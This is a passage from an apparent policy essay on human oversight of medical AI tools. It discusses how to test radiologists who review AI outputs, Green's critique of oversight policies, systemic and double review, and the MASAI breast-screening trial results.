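The case for rules about results is that nobody yet knows which processes work well enough to require everywhere. For example, asking veterinary radiologists to answer before they saw the AI's results hardly changed their overall accuracy. A law requiring that procedure might change how every radiologist works for little benefit. Requiring a result instead would let each hospital choose its own methods and would expose reviews that exist only on paper.

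Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for example by running a test when the checklist does not give a clear result. That would save money, but it would miss some of the worst cases. A hospital that has a stop button and a training certificate would clearly pass the checklist, and so avoid the test, even if its radiologists accept every AI output. The decision to test should depend on how much harm an undetected error could do, or on warning signs such as very short review times.

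A better compromise would be to require organisations to test their reviewers and report the results to the regulator, without setting a pass mark at first. An inspector could easily check whether a hospital had run the test, and the regulator would gain the evidence it needs to set reasonable pass marks later. The results would be most useful for tools like the CT detector, because their errors can be serious and later scans often reveal the right answer.

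A hospital could still run the test, get a bad result and change nothing. But evidence that radiologists miss most of the tool's errors could arguably trigger the hospital's duty under Article 26 to suspend a system that may present a risk. The prospect of having to suspend the tool may discourage hospitals from testing voluntarily, which strengthens the case for making the test compulsory.

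## What to do when individual review does not work

If radiologists miss most of the CT tool's errors, the hospital can change the screen, cut their workload and test them again. But some review tasks may be too hard for any reviewer. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies on how people should oversee algorithms that governments use, such as the risk scores some judges consult before sentencing. Green found that these policies rarely cite evidence that people can provide this oversight. In the research he reviewed, people tended to defer to algorithms, and their overrides tended to make decisions worse.

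Green also argues that such a policy can do harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe enough to use. He cites a 2016 ruling in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk, as long as they kept their discretion. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required a list of known concerns to accompany the scores. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the court should have asked whether it was accurate and fair enough to do so.

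Oversight policies can also create moral crumple zones, where human operators take the blame for a system's failures. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but their leaders had chosen the system.

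Green's conclusion about reviewers is too broad for medicine. Clinicians in the knee study were right in about two thirds of the readings where the tool was wrong, but most physicians in Biro's simulation let errors through. Such different results are a good reason to test each review before relying on it, as Green proposes.

### Evidence before adoption

Under Green's proposal for "institutional oversight", an agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it for important decisions. The agency would first ask whether the decision should involve an algorithm at all. Green would rule out some uses, such as facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the answer would depend on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could make routine decisions largely by itself, and too much human involvement might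 make them worse. If a decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In mixed cases, people would decide by default, and the agency could add the algorithm only if tests showed that it improved their decisions.

The agency would also need evidence that people can oversee the algorithm. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with laypeople to find problems quickly and then with the practitioners who would use the algorithm. Without such evidence, the agency should assume the oversight will not work. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

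Good evidence can be expensive and slow to gather. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announces a £10 million study of nearly 700,000 women over three years. The software may also change before the results are published. MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, enrolled its first women in April 2021, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its main result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The trial used version 1.7 of the software, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* already covers version 2.1.

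Waiting can also harm patients if the tool works. At the detection rates in MASAI, a programme that screens 100,000 women a year would find about 140 fewer cancers for every year it waited. But Green does not ask for a trial as large as MASAI. A hospital could run a simulation with seeded errors in a few weeks, before the tool goes live, and leave larger trials to establish whether patients do better.

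Some people want a person to decide even if an algorithm would be more accurate. Green cites research in which people considered algorithmic decisions less fair and less trustworthy than human ones, and found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. He also accepts that some decisions require ethical judgement about an individual's circumstances. A detection rate doesn't measure any of this, so a review could fail the hospital's test and still matter to patients. But patients presumably value having a person consider their case. A radiologist who accepts a flag without opening the scan has not considered it, and a hospital that lets patients think otherwise is misleading them.

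### Faults that no single reviewer can see

Even an excellent reviewer will overlook some faults because she sees too few cases. Suppose the CT tool misses 5% of bleeds in patients under 80 and 15% in older patients. In a year, one radiologist sees 40 bleeds in the younger group and 10 in the older group. If she catches every bleed the tool misses, she will find about two in younger patients and one or two in older ones, which gives her no reason to think the tool performs worse in older patients. Combining the results from 20 such radiologists makes the difference clear, because the tool misses 40 of 800 bleeds in younger patients and 30 of 200 in older patients.

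A software update can be just as hard to notice. In the comparison of mammography software, the newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. A radiologist who sees 30 of these cancers a year would see the highest score on about 28 of them instead of 26. In MASAI, that score determined whether a second radiologist read the mammogram. Under the same rule, the update would halve the share of these cancers that only one radiologist reads, from 12.9% to 6.5%. This update was an improvement, but a decline of the same size would be just as hard to notice.

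Hospitals therefore need what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, in which people look at results across many patients. In their radiology example, a clinical safety officer reviews the pattern of errors, a governance committee limits the AI tool to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor. A compliance officer can also respond to patient reports by requiring that the model be retrained.

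The safety officer cannot rely on the radiologists' overrides alone, because when the tool and the radiologist both miss a bleed, there is no override. She also needs later scans and diagnoses, broken down by patient group. Even then, she will find a fault only after it has affected several patients, so her work cannot replace checking individual scans.

Extra layers of review can also weaken oversight if everyone assumes somebody else is checking. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers.

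### When a second reviewer helps

Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of a tool's errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same error 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If they always miss the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing and 40% still get through. Between these extremes, the result depends on each reviewer's miss rate, *m*, and the correlation between their misses, ρ:

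share that both miss = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

With a correlation of 0.5, the two reviewers together miss 28%.

Reviewers who see the same AI suggestion are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If the CT tool marks a scan as clear, it may reassure both radiologists. This could help explain why two-person crews did no better than individuals in the flight simulator. Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires two people to verify a biometric match separately, which should stop one from copying the other. But both still start from the match the system proposed.

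People also miss the same things without AI, because some cases are hard for everyone. In MASAI's control group, where two radiologists read each mammogram, screening missed 26% of the cancers diagnosed by the end of the follow-up. Lång (2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, one radiologist would have missed about 33%, and two would have missed only 11% if their misses were independent. This calculation is rough because it combines different groups of women. Some of the missed cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram or had not yet developed, so more radiologists would not have found them.

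A reader with different weaknesses can add more than a similar one. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI read mammograms as an independent third reader and the two radiologists did not see its results. AuntMinnie reports that the three readers found 269 cancers among 55,581 women. The two radiologists found 250 of these, and the AI found the 19 they both missed. The AI found 246 in total, missing 23 that the radiologists caught. One radiologist and the AI together found 261, which is 11 more than the two radiologists found. These figures leave out any cancer that all three missed.

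A second reviewer also creates more false overrides. In the earlier example, Reviewer A caught 30 of 50 wrong outputs and overturned 38 of 950 correct ones. If an independent colleague has the same rates and either of them can override an output, the two will catch 42 wrong outputs and overturn about 74 correct ones. Adding the colleague therefore reduces harm only if a missed error is more than about three times as harmful as a false override. The two could discuss the cases they disagree on, as radiologists do in breast screening, but that takes more of their time.

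### Selective review in breast screening

Few hospitals can afford two independent reviewers for every output. They could instead focus human attention on the cases that seem most likely to need it, and the MASAI trial is the best test of this idea so far. In the group with AI support, the software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10, and only those that scored 10 went to two radiologists. One radiologist read the rest, about 90% of the total according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

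*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. Gommers and colleagues then counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
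| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity rose while specificity stayed the same, so the arrangement as a whole became better at distinguishing cancer from healthy tissue, rather than finding more cancers just by recalling many more women. The evidence on interval cancers is weaker than some coverage suggests. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, reports a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they did.

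The trial cannot show how much individual review contributed to this result, because the AI influenced both how many radiologists read a mammogram and what they saw on it. The 76 additional cancers are also a net figure. For example, the radiologists might have found 90 more cancers on mammograms with high scores and 14 fewer on those with low scores. In the Nottingham pilot study, readers found fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed with the tool than without it, which gives some reason to worry about such losses.

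Kristina Lång, who leads the research, told AuntMinnie that her team is running the same AI on the control group's mammograms. This will let the researchers compare how radiologists perform on low-risk and high-risk mammograms with and without AI. They are also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible in retrospect.

The weakness of selective review is that a cancer gets less human attention if the AI gives it a low score. In the comparison of software versions, both versions gave the highest score to only about 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read the other 55%, although many of those cancers may have been impossible to see.

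Other programmes may not find as many additional cancers as MASAI did. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies covering about a million screens. Where AI decided which mammograms needed more attention, cancer detection was about the same as with two radiologists (risk ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.07).

A Spanish study went further than MASAI and left the low-risk mammograms to the AI alone. According to a summary by the Institut national du cancer, France's cancer institute, radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and the detection rate rose by 15.2%, but the recall rate also rose by 14.8%. The study was not randomised. Together with MASAI, it suggests that a screening programme can reduce human review without finding fewer cancers, as long as somebody tests how the AI and the radiologists perform together.

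### Options after a failed test

Suppose the hospital's radiologists catch only 30% of the CT tool's errors. If the test reveals a cause the hospital can fix, such as too little time per scan, it makes sense to fix it and repeat the test. Until the new results arrive, the hospital could have an independent radiologist read each scan without seeing the tool's output, or switch the tool off.

If the failures are concentrated in certain cases, the hospital can stop using the tool for those cases. It might exclude patients who have had brain surgery, if staff or software can identify them before the tool's result appears. The test has to include enough errors from the patients who remain, because a good average can hide a poor result in a small group.

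Other safeguards may work better than asking the same person to look harder. The hospital could stop the tool from alerting surgeons by itself, or have software compare a scribe's allergy line with the pharmacy record. It could also order a different test. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that among women whose mammograms were negative but whom AI rated as high risk, those who had an additional MRI scan had less than a fifth of the rate of "early detection failure". An MRI scan can find a cancer that another reader of the same mammogram could not see.

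If the tool is more accurate than its reviewers, removing the review might reduce the hospital's errors. Green's proposal would allow this for routine decisions with a trustworthy algorithm. In the EU, however, the oversight duties for high-risk systems would still apply, and a decision without real human involvement could fall under Article 22 of the GDPR.

If none of these changes makes patients safer with the tool than without it, the hospital should withdraw it. Green holds that if a system needs frequent overrides to be safe, its owner should improve it or stop using it. Stopping can be difficult once staff and budgets depend on the tool. A screening programme that adopted MASAI's arrangement would need about 80% more readings if it went back to having two radiologists read every mammogram. It might not have enough radiologists for the extra readings if it had left posts unfilled while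 using the AI, so it should plan for withdrawal before adopting the AI.
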